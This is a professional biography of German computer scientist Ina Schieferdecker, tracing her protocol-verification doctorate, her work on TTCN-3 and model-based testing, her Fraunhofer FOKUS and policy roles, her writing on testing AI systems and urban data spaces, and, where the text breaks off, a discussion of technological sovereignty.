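# Ina Schieferdecker: a professional biography, from software testing research to German research policy

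## Studies, doctorate and work on software testing, 1985–2014

Ina Schieferdecker is a German computer scientist and an honorary professor at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). She helped create TTCN-3, a standard language for testing communication systems. She later co-directed the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS and led a directorate at Germany's federal research ministry. She now works as an independent researcher, according to her International Conference on Software Engineering profile.

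Much of her research before 2015 concerned distributed systems, in which software on several networked machines works together by exchanging messages. The machines follow a protocol, a set of rules that governs the order of messages and how long each side waits for an answer. *A Methodology for Specification-Based Performance Analysis of Protocols* explains that such rules are hard to write because the processes run in different places, share resources at the same time, change their behavior over time, and communicate over unreliable channels with random delays.

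Those conditions also make the finished software hard to test. The network may lose a message, delay it, or deliver it after one that was sent later, so a test can fail one day and pass the next on the same inputs. The number of possible orders grows quickly. Two machines that each perform ten independent steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways. Conformance testing checks from outside whether a system behaves as its specification or standard requires, so the tester can only send messages and observe what comes back, which reveals almost nothing about the order of the steps. If the tester sends requests A and B and the reply to B arrives first, the server may have handled B first, or the network may have swapped the requests on the way in or the replies on the way out. If no reply arrives, the tester cannot tell whether the server crashed or the reply was lost.

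### Studies and doctorate in Berlin

According to *Curriculum vitæ of Ina K. Schieferdecker*, she studied mathematical computer science at Humboldt University in East Berlin from September 1985 to August 1990. Her diploma thesis, supervised by Joachim Fischer, dealt with a "simulation data base", a tool for analysing prototypes of systems specified as sets of states. After the Berlin Wall fell, she went to TU Berlin in West Berlin on a grant for supplementary studies in the first half of 1990. That summer she spent two months at Charles University in Prague, working on the design and modelling of communication protocols. The Berlin Senate gave her diploma thesis its Joachim Tiburtius Award in November 1991.

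By then she had moved to TU Berlin for her doctorate, under Adam Wolisz and Radu Popescu-Zeletin. She completed it in 1994. TU Berlin's catalogue dates her thesis, Schieferdecker (1994), *Performance-Oriented Specification of Communication Protocols and Verification of Deterministic Bounds*, to November of that year, and a library record for the printed edition of the same title, Schieferdecker (1995), includes the note "Diss., 1994". Green Talents' *Professor Schieferdecker*, a short biography from an award programme for young researchers, also gives 1994. Her CV ends the doctorate in September 1993, which is probably when her time as a doctoral student ended, because she started at FOKUS the following month.

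The subject was quality of service, meaning measurable properties of a connection such as delay and throughput. Faster networks and new communication services had brought stricter requirements, and Schieferdecker wanted designers to address them in a protocol's formal specification, before anyone built the protocol. She started from LOTOS, a standardised specification language from the family of process algebras, which describe a system as processes that perform actions and synchronise on them. Plain LOTOS can express that a reply follows a request, but not how soon. Her extension, LOTOTIS, added quantities for time, parallelism and nondeterminism (the choices that a specification leaves open), and a way to monitor the system as it executes.

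She stated the requirements in a temporal logic called AMTL, a version of MTL that refers to actions. A formula can specify that whenever one action occurs, another must follow within a given time. The thesis supplied decision procedures for checking whether a LOTOTIS specification meets such requirements. Schieferdecker and Wolisz (1993) had treated the same problem a year earlier in a technical report, *Verifying Performance Bounds of Communication Protocols*.

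What she verified were deterministic bounds, limits that hold in every possible run and not merely on average. A small illustration, which does not come from the thesis, shows the difference. A sender transmits a message and repeats it every 50 milliseconds until an acknowledgement comes back. The channel loses at most two transmissions in a row, and a transmission that survives takes at most 20 milliseconds. In the worst case the copies sent at 0 and 50 milliseconds disappear and the copy sent at 100 gets through. With N losses, a timeout T and a maximum transit time D, the bound is

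N × T + D = 2 × 50 + 20 = 120 milliseconds.

Most messages would arrive within 20 milliseconds, so the average delay would be far lower, but a designer who needs a guarantee can rely only on the 120-millisecond bound. If the channel could lose any number of copies in a row, there would be no bound, however rare the losses were.

Her method works only when the specification has a finite number of states, although the system may cycle through them forever. It can therefore handle some protocols that keep resending, but not those with a queue of unlimited length. Proofs of this kind also apply only to the specification, which a programmer may still implement wrongly. She turned next to testing, which is used to find such mistakes.

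### FOKUS, the professorships and Testing Technologies

When Schieferdecker joined FOKUS as a researcher in October 1993, the institute belonged to GMD, the German national research centre for computing, which also published her thesis in its report series. FOKUS became a Fraunhofer institute when GMD merged into the Fraunhofer Society in 2001. Schieferdecker headed the institute's competence centre for Testing, Interoperability and Performance from January 1996 to December 2005, according to the dates she gives, and a second one, for Modeling and Testing, from January 2005 to December 2013. Green Talents credits her with establishing both centres.

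The change of name matches a change in the work. Around 2000 her group was testing CORBA, a standard that lets programs on different machines call one another. Her dblp publication list, *Ina Schieferdecker*, includes a 2001 report on conformance tests for CORBA products and a paper on whether those products could work together. Ten years later, many of the titles are about models from which a tool can produce tests.

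Alongside this work, she lectured at TU Berlin from 1995 and became professor of the design and testing of communication-based systems there in November 2003. In 2004 she won the Alfried Krupp prize for young university teachers. In May 2011 she moved to the Free University of Berlin as professor of model-driven engineering and quality assurance. According to her CV, that professorship ended in December 2014, immediately before she became co-director of FOKUS, but FU Berlin's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Ina Schieferdecker* lists her as head of the research group until September 2015. She may have kept the group for some months after giving up the chair, but neither source explains the difference.

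In September 2000 she also co-founded Testing Technologies IST GmbH, and was its chief executive until December 2006. Its entry at ITEA, a European programme for industrial software research, describes it as a spin-off of FOKUS that dealt in "TTCN-3 alone". For those six years she led a FOKUS research group, served as an expert on the TTCN-3 standard and headed a firm whose business depended on that standard. Such overlaps are common in standardisation, where many of the experts work for companies that will use or sell the result. The University of Göttingen's *Further Development and Maintenance of TTCN-3*, a project page covering 2002 to 2023, lists Testing Technologies as a partner alongside Ericsson, Nokia, FOKUS and Elvior, another maker of TTCN-3 tools.

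### How a TTCN-3 test works

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) maintains TTCN-3, the Testing and Test Control Notation version 3. In its predecessor, the Tree and Tabular Combined Notation, engineers wrote tests as tables. TTCN-3 kept the initials but replaced the tables with a notation that resembles an ordinary programming language and has built-in constructs for the problems of testing over a network.

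A test runs in one or more *test components*, each acting as a partner of the system under test. One component might act as a caller and another as the person called. Components send and receive through *ports*, and each port that handles messages queues them as they arrive. A *template* describes a message and can fix some fields while leaving others open, so a test can require the right transaction number but accept any time of day. *Timers* limit how long the test waits.

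Because the tester cannot know what will happen next, an *alternative* (`alt` in the language) lists the events the test can handle and what to do in each case. Each component sets a *verdict* of pass, fail or inconclusive. A further value, error, is for faults in the test system itself. A verdict can only get worse, so a later "pass" does not erase a component's "fail", and the test as a whole takes the worst verdict of any component.

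A minimal test sends a request and allows two seconds for the answer:

```
p.send(request);
t.start(2.0);
alt {
  [] p.receive(rightReply) { t.stop; setverdict(pass); }
  [] p.receive             { t.stop; setverdict(fail); }
  [] t.timeout             { setverdict(fail); }
}
```

Here `p` is a port, `t` is a timer, and `request` and `rightReply` are templates. When the test system reaches the `alt`, it takes a snapshot of the queue and the timer and tries the three branches from top to bottom. If the message at the head of the queue matches `rightReply`, the test passes. For any other message, the second branch applies and the test fails. If nothing has arrived and the timer has run out, the third branch applies. If no branch applies, the system takes a new snapshot and tries again.

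The second branch is easy to forget, but without it a wrong reply would stay at the head of the queue and match nothing until the timer expired, and the test would record no reply from a system that had answered. The order of the branches also matters, because a branch that accepts any message would take the right reply if it came first. When no reply arrives, "fail" is the correct verdict only if the standard requires an answer within two seconds and the connection is reliable. Over a network that can lose messages, a careful author would write `inconc`, for inconclusive, and run the test again.

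*Adapters* handle the network and message format, so the example does not depend on particular ones. A codec turns the request into the bits that the real protocol uses, and a system adapter sends them over the connection, for instance an internet socket or a radio link. Replies take the same route in reverse. A platform adapter provides the clock for the timers. An engineer can therefore run the same test against a simulation in the laboratory and later against a finished device by changing the adapter. However, adapters can also contain mistakes, and a faulty codec can make a correct system fail the test.

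Schieferdecker worked on TTCN-3 as an ETSI expert from December 1998 to February 2014. As rapporteur, she was responsible for drafting three parts of the standard: the core language, the runtime interfaces and the control interfaces. Everything in the example belongs to the core language. The runtime interfaces connect a test to the system and platform adapters, and the control interfaces cover the codecs and the management of a test run. Because the interfaces are standard, engineers don't have to rewrite an adapter for every vendor's tool.

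TTCN-3 was a joint effort. dblp lists six authors for the introduction to the language published in *Computer Networks* in 2003: Jens Grabowski, Dieter Hogrefe, György Réthy, Schieferdecker, Anthony Wiles and Colin Willcock. Grabowski, at Göttingen, later led several of the ETSI task forces that maintained the language. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *TTCN-3 and UTP* also credits the institute's quality engineering unit, rather than any one person, with advancing it.

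Much of her research in these years extended TTCN-3 beyond telephone networks. Papers from 2003 and 2005 apply it to web services, and one from 2006 applies it to load tests, in which many test components on several machines simulate many users. TT-Medal, a European project that ran until 2005, aimed to turn the language into a test platform for industry. Fraunhofer FOKUS reported that the project won the ITEA Achievement Award in October 2005.

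### From writing tests to deriving them

Engineers who write tests in TTCN-3 still have to think of every test themselves. This is slow for a protocol with dozens of message types, and the tests they miss are often the ones that would have found the fault. In her second line of standards work, at an industry consortium, the Object Management Group, Schieferdecker tried to base tests on the diagrams that software designers already make.

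Those drawings often use UML, a graphical modelling language. A UML sequence diagram shows the parties to an exchange as vertical lines and their messages as arrows between them, which is already close to a test. The UML Testing Profile (UTP) adds terms for testing, so a designer can mark one party as the system under test and another as a test component, then add a time limit and a verdict. The request-and-reply example above would become a diagram with two lines and two arrows, and a tool could translate it into TTCN-3. Schieferdecker describes herself as the profile's initiator and the head of the consortium behind it, from February 2001 to September 2006. In preparatory work in 2000, she, Grabowski and Ekkart Rudolph wrote about a test format that drew on both UML and Message Sequence Charts, an older diagram language from telecommunications. In 2003 she published a paper with Zhen Ru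 Dai, Grabowski and Axel Rennoch relating the profile to TTCN-3. In 2005 Justyna Zander, Dai, Schieferdecker and George Din published a method for turning the diagrams into executable tests.

A diagram of this kind is still one test that one person has drawn. Model-based testing goes further and derives the test cases from a formal or graphical model of how the system should behave. Take a connection with three states: idle, waiting and connected. A request leads from idle to waiting. From there an acceptance leads to connected and a refusal back to idle, and closing the connection also leads back to idle. If the rule is that the tests must use every transition at least once, a tool can find two sequences that suffice:

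- request, acceptance, close
- request, refusal

When the designers add a state, they change the model and the tool regenerates the tests, so they no longer have to search hundreds of scripts for the ones that need fixing.

Some of the techniques for this come from the kind of verification in Schieferdecker's thesis. A model checker, a program that searches all the states of a model, can also generate tests. The engineer has it check the false statement that the system never reaches a certain state, and the counterexample it finds is a path to that state, which can be used as a test. In a 2009 paper, Sebastian Wieczorek and six colleagues, with Schieferdecker listed last, used model checking to generate tests for services that have to work together, according to dblp.

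The approach shifts effort more than it reduces it, because somebody has to build the model and keep it up to date. Realistic models can also have far more states than a tool can search, and an error in the model carries over into the tests. If a team generates both the program and the tests from one model, the tests will not reveal where that model misrepresents what the customer wanted, so the model used for testing needs to be somewhat independent of the one used for construction.

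Industrial trials were therefore important, and two European projects provided them. D-MINT, whose German part ran from April 2007 to December 2009, brought model-based testing into companies. DIAMONDS, from October 2010 to June 2013, applied it to security. In 2013, Martin Schneider, Jürgen Großmann, Schieferdecker and Andrej Pietschker published a technique called behavioural fuzzing. Ordinary fuzzing feeds a program malformed data, whereas behavioural fuzzing starts from a model of a valid exchange and disrupts the sequence of messages, for example by leaving out a login step, to see whether the system wrongly continues. Schieferdecker lists ITEA exhibition awards for both projects and a 2016 EUREKA Innovation Award for DIAMONDS.

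### Real-time systems and the 2009 paper

The test in the example can pass even when the reply misses the two-second limit. If the reply arrives just after the timer expires, while the test computer is busy with something else, the next snapshot contains both the reply and the expired timer. The test then passes because the branch for the right reply comes first. This hardly matters for a telephone call, but it can make the verdict worthless for car electronics, where a control unit may have only milliseconds to react.

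Car makers were by then using TTCN-3 for AUTOSAR, the industry's common software architecture, but the language did not meet many of their other requirements. *Testing Embedded Systems in the Automotive Industry with TTCN-3*, a presentation of the TEMEA research project, which began in spring 2008, lists three of these: timed behaviour, continuous behaviour and closed-loop control. Brake pressure, for instance, is a continuous curve rather than a series of messages. In a closed loop, the test system must keep adjusting its signals in response to the control unit's latest actions, as a real car would.

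In 2009, Großmann, Diana Serbanescu and Schieferdecker presented "Testing Embedded Real Time Systems with TTCN-3" at ICST, an international conference on software testing. They proposed extending the language itself to handle time. The standard now includes a real-time package that lets a test read a clock and wait until a set moment, and that time-stamps each message when it arrives at a port. The time stamp prevents errors when the computer running the test is busy. Suppose a control unit must answer within 10 milliseconds and does so after 9, but the test doesn't process the message until 14. A test that checks its own timer at that point records 14 and wrongly fails the unit, while the time stamp still shows 9. Serbanescu continued work on the subject in a doctoral thesis at the Free University, *Testing Framework for Real-time And Embedded Systems* (2013), which Schieferdecker supervised.

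Ten years later the paper won ICST's Most Influential Paper Award for practical impact. The conference chooses from papers it accepted a decade earlier, and in 2019 it gave a separate award for scientific impact to an Italian group's tool for testing web services, according to the Pisa research institute ISTI-CNR (2019). Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Automated Software testing* (2019) gives two reasons for the practical award: the extension had become part of the TTCN-3 standard and had proved successful in industry. ETSI's adoption of the extension is the firmer reason, since the Fraunhofer notice names no companies and gives no figures for faults found or time saved. Schieferdecker said in the notice that fundamental developments such as testing technologies "sometimes require a lot of patience".

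According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *German Award for Software Quality 2021 goes to Ina Schieferdecker* (2021), she was the first winner of the award, which was set up in 2021 by the software quality association ASQF, the testing group of the German Informatics Society, and the German Testing Board. The prize is for service to software quality in a broad sense, and Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Deutscher Preis für Software-Qualität 2026*, a later call for nominations, counts public advocacy and community work alongside research. Schieferdecker had been a member of all three bodies and president of ASQF until 2019, so the award came from colleagues who knew her work at first hand rather than from outside assessors.

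## Research director and government adviser, 2015–2019

On 1 January 2015 Schieferdecker became a director of Fraunhofer FOKUS, the institute she had joined as a researcher in 1993. She headed it with Manfred Hauswirth, who had become executive director three months earlier. He had succeeded Radu Popescu-Zeletin, one of her doctoral supervisors. According to the announcement of her appointment (EuropaWire, 2015), FOKUS did applied research on communication networks and their uses in industry, transport and public administration.

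It is less clear how the two directors divided the work. Hauswirth's title suggests that he ran general management. Schieferdecker said she would continue working on quality assurance for complex distributed systems and on making urban infrastructure more resilient, so her responsibilities seem to have matched her research field. The February 2015 announcement still described her as a professor at the Free University, which supports the later of the two end dates for that post.

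In January 2016 Schieferdecker returned to TU Berlin as professor of Quality Engineering of Open Distributed Systems, a chair she held alongside her directorship until September 2019. A distributed system is open when machines and programs from different owners can join it, so no single owner can test the whole system before people start to use it. A city's computer systems are an example, and cities took up much of her time in these years. By her own account, she was also the spokesperson of Berlin's Smart City network from December 2016 to May 2019.

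### From open data to urban data spaces

Her work on public data went back to 2011, when she and Wolfgang Both wrote an open data strategy for Berlin covering organisation, law and technology. In 2012 she co-wrote a study of open government data in Germany for the Federal Ministry of the Interior, with Jens Klessmann as first author. Open data are data that anyone may use and pass on, such as a city's published statistics. They are only part of the data a city needs, since private companies hold much of the rest and public offices cannot publish everything they have.

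The federal research ministry (BMBF) commissioned three Fraunhofer institutes to study the wider problem. *Urbane Datenräume* (Schieferdecker, Bruns and colleagues, 2018) defines an urban data space as a digital space containing data relevant to a municipality's politics, administration and economy, and the metadata needed to find and use them. A shorter guide for local authorities, *Handreichung zur Studie »Urbane Datenräume«* (Schieferdecker, Bruns and colleagues, 2019), adds that an urban data space need not be a single database, because the data can stay where their providers keep them while users reach them through a central point of access.

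A city that wants to move a bus route out of a polluted street might use air readings from its environmental office, passenger counts from the municipal transport company, data from a maker of navigation systems on where cars slow down, and cycle paths mapped by volunteers in OpenStreetMap. In a data space, all four keep their own data and contribute a catalogue entry, which states what the data cover, their format and their terms of use, and an interface through which a planner's program can fetch them. The study has three levels of access: free, internal and commercial. In this example, the air readings and the map might be free to use, the passenger counts restricted to internal use, and the traffic data available for a fee.

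German law at the time had no uniform rule on who could use data collected on city streets, such as a navigation company's data. The rules varied by type of data and by industry. In practice, whoever controlled the equipment that collected the data decided who could use them, as the Federal Ministry of Transport had already concluded for mobility data. Commercial providers, rather than the city, often owned that equipment, so companies earned money from valuable data that residents produced on municipal streets. The 2019 guide cites an estimate that the European data market was worth more than €65 billion, with €12.9 billion going to companies in Germany, and local budgets gained little from it.

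The researchers examined what data Bonn, Cologne, Dortmund and Emden held. The local authorities and their companies had plenty of data and usually controlled them, but departments stored them separately and often nobody had an overview. City planners made little use of mobility and energy data, or of data bought from companies. Both publications report that the cities had promoted or introduced data-based business models only in isolated cases, but the guide also states, somewhat inconsistently, that none of the four had put one into practice.

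Four cities are too few to represent Germany, and these four had already begun smart-city programmes and set up offices to coordinate them. Other municipalities were probably further behind. The stocktaking is therefore better evidence that the problem existed even in relatively advanced cities than of how common the problem was.

Schieferdecker and colleagues advised cities not to wait for a complete legal settlement, which they expected to take years. In the meantime, a city could check in every contract whether it would have access to the data, whether it could transfer the data to another system, who was liable for errors, and whether the terms complied with data protection law. It should also build its infrastructure on open interfaces, following DIN SPEC 91357, a German specification for "open urban platforms". The aim was to avoid lock-in, where a customer cannot change supplier without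 losing data or rebuilding its systems.

They advised cities to publish data openly where this served transparency or sustainability, but to charge for other data and bring in municipal companies to do so. In many German states, local government law allows a municipality to go into business only for a public purpose and within its means, and only if a private firm could not do the job better or, under the stricter version of the rule, equally well. Each city would have to decide case by case which data to give away.

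The European Data Portal's *Urban data space* reports that city officials, researchers and smart-city specialists discussed the results at a panel in Berlin. Cuno, Bruns and colleagues then published a paper on the subject, *Data Governance and Sovereignty in Urban Data Spaces* (2019), in an international journal. Schieferdecker was the last of the five authors, all of whom worked at FOKUS's System Quality Center, which she had built up.

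### The Weizenbaum Institute

In 2014 the German government decided to establish a publicly funded institute for research on the internet and society, and the BMBF opened a competition for it the following year. On 23 May 2017 the ministry chose a consortium from Berlin and Brandenburg (Freie Universität Berlin, *German Internet Institute*, 2017). Its seven members were the Free University, Humboldt University, TU Berlin, the Berlin University of the Arts, the University of Potsdam, Fraunhofer FOKUS and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, which coordinated the bid (Wissenschaftsrat, 2024).

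The partners founded the institute on 21 September 2017, according to BMBF's *Evaluierungsbericht Weizenbaum Institut*, and the ministry was to fund it for up to ten years. Braincity Berlin's *German Internet Institute opens in Berlin* (2017) reports funding of up to €50 million for the first five years. The founders named the institute after Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a German-American computer scientist who had called for the responsible use of computers. Its researchers studied the ethical, legal and economic aspects of the internet and people's ability to take part in a digital society.

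Schieferdecker's fellow founding directors included Martin Emmer, a communication researcher at the Free University, and Axel Metzger, a law professor at Humboldt University. She was the technologist of the group, and told the Berlin University Alliance that she had to keep reminding her colleagues that "tech is not something that just happens", because people make it. Her publications from the period deal with the effects of software on decisions that matter to society. In them she thanks several Weizenbaum researchers for discussions, including her former doctoral student Diana Serbanescu.

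The ministry planned regular reviews, and the funding came in stages of three and two years. In April 2024, well after Schieferdecker had left, the Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises the federal and state governments on science, evaluated the institute positively, according to Weizenbaum-Institut's *Forschung für die vernetzte Gesellschaft*. The institute presented this document to lawmakers to discuss its future funding, so it emphasizes favorable results.

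### The council and its report on digitalisation

Schieferdecker joined the WBGU, the German Advisory Council on Global Change, in 2016. The federal government had set up this independent body of researchers in 1992, before the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, to advise it on environmental and development problems. The council can only recommend policies. She also belonged to other advisory bodies, including the Hightech Forum, which advised the government on research and innovation, and an expert group at the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy.

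In 2019 the WBGU published *Our Common Digital Future*, a flagship report of some 500 pages. The council's main argument was that digitalisation would not make societies sustainable unless governments steered it in that direction. Digital technology can, for example, match electricity demand to wind and solar supply, but it also makes it cheaper and faster to produce, ship and consume goods. The council expected that, without political direction, this second effect would increase the use of energy and raw materials. It wanted governments to address at the same time the social consequences, such as surveillance and inequality, and the longer-term question of how people and intelligent machines should live together.

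The council saw uses for AI in areas such as environmental monitoring, but also risks to privacy and to people's control over decisions. It defined AI as a branch of computer science concerned with software for tasks that require what people typically call intelligence. Schieferdecker quotes this definition in a chapter of *(Un)ergründlich?*, a FOKUS collection edited by Krenn, Hunt and Parycek (2020), and adds that experts have no uniform definition. The council's definition covers both programs that follow hand-written rules and programs that learn from data.

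A serious difficulty for the council's argument is that nobody may have the power to do the steering it calls for. The urban data study had found that German cities often lacked control even of data from their own streets, and that global corporations ran most of the large platforms. Even a German government that accepted every recommendation would have limited influence over these companies. The council partly anticipated this by proposing a United Nations summit on digitalisation and sustainability and drafting an international charter. These proposals identify who should act, but the difficulty remains because the states where the largest companies are based would have to agree.

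The report was a joint work, so it may not reflect Schieferdecker's own views in every detail. She signed two essays on a "digitalised sustainability society" with Dirk Messner, one of the council's two chairs, in 2018 and 2019, the second subtitled "opportunities and risks of the digital age". Her own position is clearer in *Responsible Software Engineering* (Schieferdecker, 2020), where she asks developers to consider the energy and resources that software consumes, and wants public research funding to refer explicitly to the UN's sustainable development goals. She returned to the environmental impact of AI after 2023.

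### Testing and trust in AI

During these years, Schieferdecker wrote her first texts on how to check AI systems. In *How to Safeguard AI* (2019), she, Großmann and Schneider approached the subject as testing researchers. She had worked with both on security tests at FOKUS. She developed this work further in her chapter for the FOKUS collection, "Vertrauen in KI-basierte Systeme schaffen" ("Creating trust in AI-based systems").

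The chapter opens with accidents. An Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996. Two Teslas on autopilot drove under lorry trailers crossing the road, in 2016 and 2019. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software had pushed their noses down. These cases support her point that faulty software can kill, but only the Tesla accidents involved what most people would call AI. The rocket and the aircraft failed because the designers of their conventional software had overlooked situations that later occurred.

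She treats AI separately because a learned program has no complete specification. AI is always software, she writes, but the usual methods of checking software only seem to work on it. A conventional program for sorting numbers either sorts them or doesn't, whereas a program that recognises objects in pictures will make some mistakes, and somebody has to decide how many are acceptable for each use. She sees three particular problems for testers: some systems keep changing as they learn, the amounts of data are enormous, and often nobody knows what the correct answer should be.

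Testers call the last of these the oracle problem. In a TTCN-3 test, the author writes down the correct reply beforehand, but nobody can do that for every picture a car's camera might take. On this point Schieferdecker cites a 2011 paper by Xie and colleagues on metamorphic testing, which compares a program's answers with one another. If a program recognises a pedestrian in a photograph, it should also recognise one in a slightly darker copy. When the two answers differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without needing a list of correct answers, but a program that misses the pedestrian in both pictures still passes the test.

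Another group of tools measures how thoroughly the tests have exercised a system. In model-based testing, an engineer can require the tests to cover every transition in the model at least once. A neural network has no such list of transitions, so tools like DeepXplore count roughly how many of its artificial neurons the test data have activated. Schieferdecker lists DeepXplore alongside DLFuzz and TensorFuzz, and mentions DeepTest for testing cars under realistic conditions. A high count shows that the tests have reached much of the network, but not that its answers were right or that the test images included conditions that could cause an accident, such as fog or an unusual trailer.

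For systems that act in the physical world, she points to Fulton and Platzer's proposal to combine formal proofs with a monitor that watches the system while it runs. Such a monitor might make a car brake whenever the distance to the vehicle ahead falls below a proven safe limit, whatever the learned controller is doing. This guarantee is much stronger than a test result, but it covers only the written rule and fails if the sensor measures the distance wrongly. The proposal fits her conclusion that engineers have to check AI systems in operation as well as during development, because they change too much for a single inspection.

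She also hoped testing could help make systems fairer and easier to explain. Tools that generate test data could fill gaps in training data, for example by giving a face-recognition program enough faces from every relevant group. Test cases written from a user's point of view could show people what a system does in a given situation. Both suggestions are sensible but incomplete. Balanced data do not determine what counts as fair treatment in, say, a bank's loan decisions, and inputs and results show how a system behaved but not why.

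In *Responsible Software Engineering*, Schieferdecker turns from methods to the duties of the people who should use them. She argues that those in power should build sustainability into software, and that developers should consider how digital business models affect society. Society as a whole should direct research funding towards agreed goals, and every project should use methods that match the harm its software could do. Professionals should take a "Weizenbaumian Oath", a promise to design and use software responsibly, and training programmes for software testers should teach its principles.

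This is the closest either chapter comes to certification. Schieferdecker mentions the training scheme of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies testers, but she does not propose a certificate for AI systems or say who would issue one. An oath without a body to investigate complaints relies on the conscience of the people who take it. She sees a similar weakness in the ethics guidelines of the time, including those of the European Commission's expert group and the Algo.Rules, a German list of nine rules for algorithmic systems. She writes that such initiatives remain ineffective unless they lead to timely implementation, but leaves open how to turn them into national and international rules.

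She also writes in the chapter that trustworthy software is now "more about acceptance than technical quality", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of her work. People need to accept a system before they will use it, but they can also accept a bad one. In their introduction to the FOKUS collection, Krenn and colleagues warn that people are poor supervisors of algorithms when they agree with predictions uncritically. A badly tested system would then be more dangerous if it were popular. Her testing chapter avoids this problem by tying trustworthiness to properties such as correctness, reliability and security, which engineers can at least partly check.

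She considered the methods unfinished and wrote that research on verifying systems that learn from data was only beginning. By the time both chapters appeared in 2020, she had given up her posts at FOKUS, TU Berlin and the Weizenbaum Institute, and her seat on the WBGU, to join the BMBF, the ministry that had funded much of this work.

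## Director-General at the research ministry, 2019–2023

Schieferdecker joined the ministry on 1 October 2019, under the research minister Anja Karliczek. As a Director-General, she headed one of its directorates (*Abteilungen*). She left her institute, her chair and her seat on the WBGU, and withdrew from much of her committee work. Her CV lists fifteen positions that ended in September 2019, including places on the juries of the German Environmental Award and the Berlin Science Award.

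### What a Director-General does

BMBF's *Organisationsplan* (2020), an organisation chart dated 16 March, shows the minister and four state secretaries at the top. Two were parliamentary state secretaries, members of the Bundestag who supported the minister politically. The other two were career officials who ran the administration and divided the eight directorates between them. Schieferdecker headed Directorate 5, which had two subdirectorates and ten divisions. The divisions do most of the detailed work, such as drafting calls for research proposals.

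Schieferdecker reported to Wolf-Dieter Lukas, one of the two permanent state secretaries. He had previously headed her directorate, according to BMBF's *Organisationsplan* (2018), so many of the programmes she took over had begun under him.

A Director-General can set priorities, send a draft back or argue for more money, but more senior officials make the important decisions. A BMBF paper (2023) on AI in public administration, written about six months after Schieferdecker left, gives an example. The heads of the division, the subdirectorate and the directorate each passed the proposal up, and a state secretary had the final decision. The idea came from the Bundestag's budget committee, which had asked for a plan in November 2023 and wanted a report by the end of the following March.

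Parliament also approves the money, and other ministries have to agree to any strategy that affects them. A directorate's programmes therefore reflect decisions by the ministry and the government, and nobody can credit them to the directorate's head alone. Schieferdecker's papers are evidence of her own views.

### A new name for the directorate

Under Lukas the directorate was called "Research for Digitalisation and Innovation", and the WBGU still used that name when it announced Schieferdecker's move. The chart of March 2020 lists it as "Research for Technological Sovereignty and Innovation", so the name changed within her first six months. The charts don't show who proposed the change. Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Prof. Dr. Ina Schieferdecker*, a speaker biography for a 2022 conference, still uses the old name.

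The work was broader than either name suggests. Bayern Innovativ's *Prof. Dr. Ina Schieferdecker* lists quantum technologies, materials, microelectronics, communication, software and AI, and the future of work and value creation. The 2020 chart adds supercomputing, autonomous driving, batteries and research on civil security. One division dealt with regional innovation. Another dealt with both SPRIND, the new federal agency for radical inventions, and Gaia-X, a European project for shared data infrastructure. Much of this was outside Schieferdecker's own field, as she had spent most of her career on software.

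### Programmes on AI, chips and manufacturing

The largest AI programme of these years began before her appointment, when the federal government adopted an AI strategy in November 2018. The strategy provided €3 billion through 2025 for research, for helping companies use the results and for training. In 2020 the government raised the sum to €5 billion as part of its pandemic recovery package. Several ministries shared the money, so the total is a poor guide to the budget of any one directorate.

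One lasting result was permanent funding for five university AI research centres, in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen, Dortmund/Bonn and Dresden/Leipzig. They had begun as fixed-term projects, but in July 2022 the federal government and the states where they are based began to fund them permanently. This lets the centres offer researchers long-term posts, which matters because companies pay AI researchers far more than universities do. The AI division in Schieferdecker's directorate worked on this area, but the change also required the states' agreement.

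A second programme, the federal government's microelectronics framework programme for 2021 to 2024, was subtitled "Trustworthy and sustainable. For Germany and Europe" and had a budget of about €400 million. It paid for research on chips and on the tools for designing and making them. Schieferdecker's term is hard to judge by the programme's results, because the programme continued for a year and a half after she left and such work can take decades to reach a factory.

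Industrie 4.0, a government initiative launched in 2011, aimed to connect machines, products and people so that factories could partly regulate themselves. The research ministry and the economics ministry funded research, test centres for small firms and common technical standards. In 2021 the research ministry followed it with the programme "The Future of Value Creation". Schieferdecker and the economist Christoph March, who also worked at the ministry, judged Industrie 4.0 a success. They pointed out that manufacturing still contributed almost 20% of German GDP, more than twice the share in France or Britain, and that Germany had the third-largest share of related patent applications at the European Patent Office.

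Those figures are weaker evidence than they look. German manufacturing was already strong in 2011, and the government chose the field for that reason, so the sector might have done as well without the initiative. March and Schieferdecker were also officials assessing their own ministry's work, and they conceded that many smaller firms had yet to adopt the technology.

### The papers on technological sovereignty

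The assessment comes from the second of two papers in which Schieferdecker and March explained the idea behind the directorate's new name. The first, *Digitale Innovationen und Technologiesouveränität* (Schieferdecker and March, 2020), was a six-page article in *Wirtschaftsdienst*, a German journal of economic policy. The second, *Technological Sovereignty as Ability, not Autarky* (March and Schieferdecker, 2021), was a working paper with a much fuller argument, and *International Studies Review* published the journal version in April 2023. According to a note on the first page, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the ministry.

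They wrote it because people were using the term "technological sovereignty" in incompatible ways. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance, the dispute over Huawei's role in 5G networks and the shortage of masks and vaccines in the pandemic had prompted calls for such sovereignty. Some critics took these calls to mean that Europe should make everything itself.

March and Schieferdecker start from the older idea of political sovereignty. A state is sovereign if a legitimate and effective authority has the final say at home and no outside power controls it. March and Schieferdecker treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, though some legal scholars treat it as all or nothing. They reason that a state can have the right to do something but lack the means. A government may ban insecure network equipment, for instance, but the ban will achieve little if nobody in the country can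 tell which equipment is insecure.

They define technological sovereignty as a political community's ability to shape, by its own decisions, the development and use of technologies that affect its political and economic sovereignty. This requires skills ranging from recognising and assessing a new technology to producing it and building it into larger systems. They also assume that designers build values into technology, so a government that only regulates finished products acts too late. Schieferdecker had argued much the same about software in 2020.

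Ability means knowing enough to make a technology, or to judge someone else's version of it, and then being free to buy it abroad, whereas autarky would mean making all the key technologies at home. A country with good network engineers can inspect a foreign supplier's equipment, ask for changes and go elsewhere if the supplier refuses, instead of having to take the equipment on trust or do without it.

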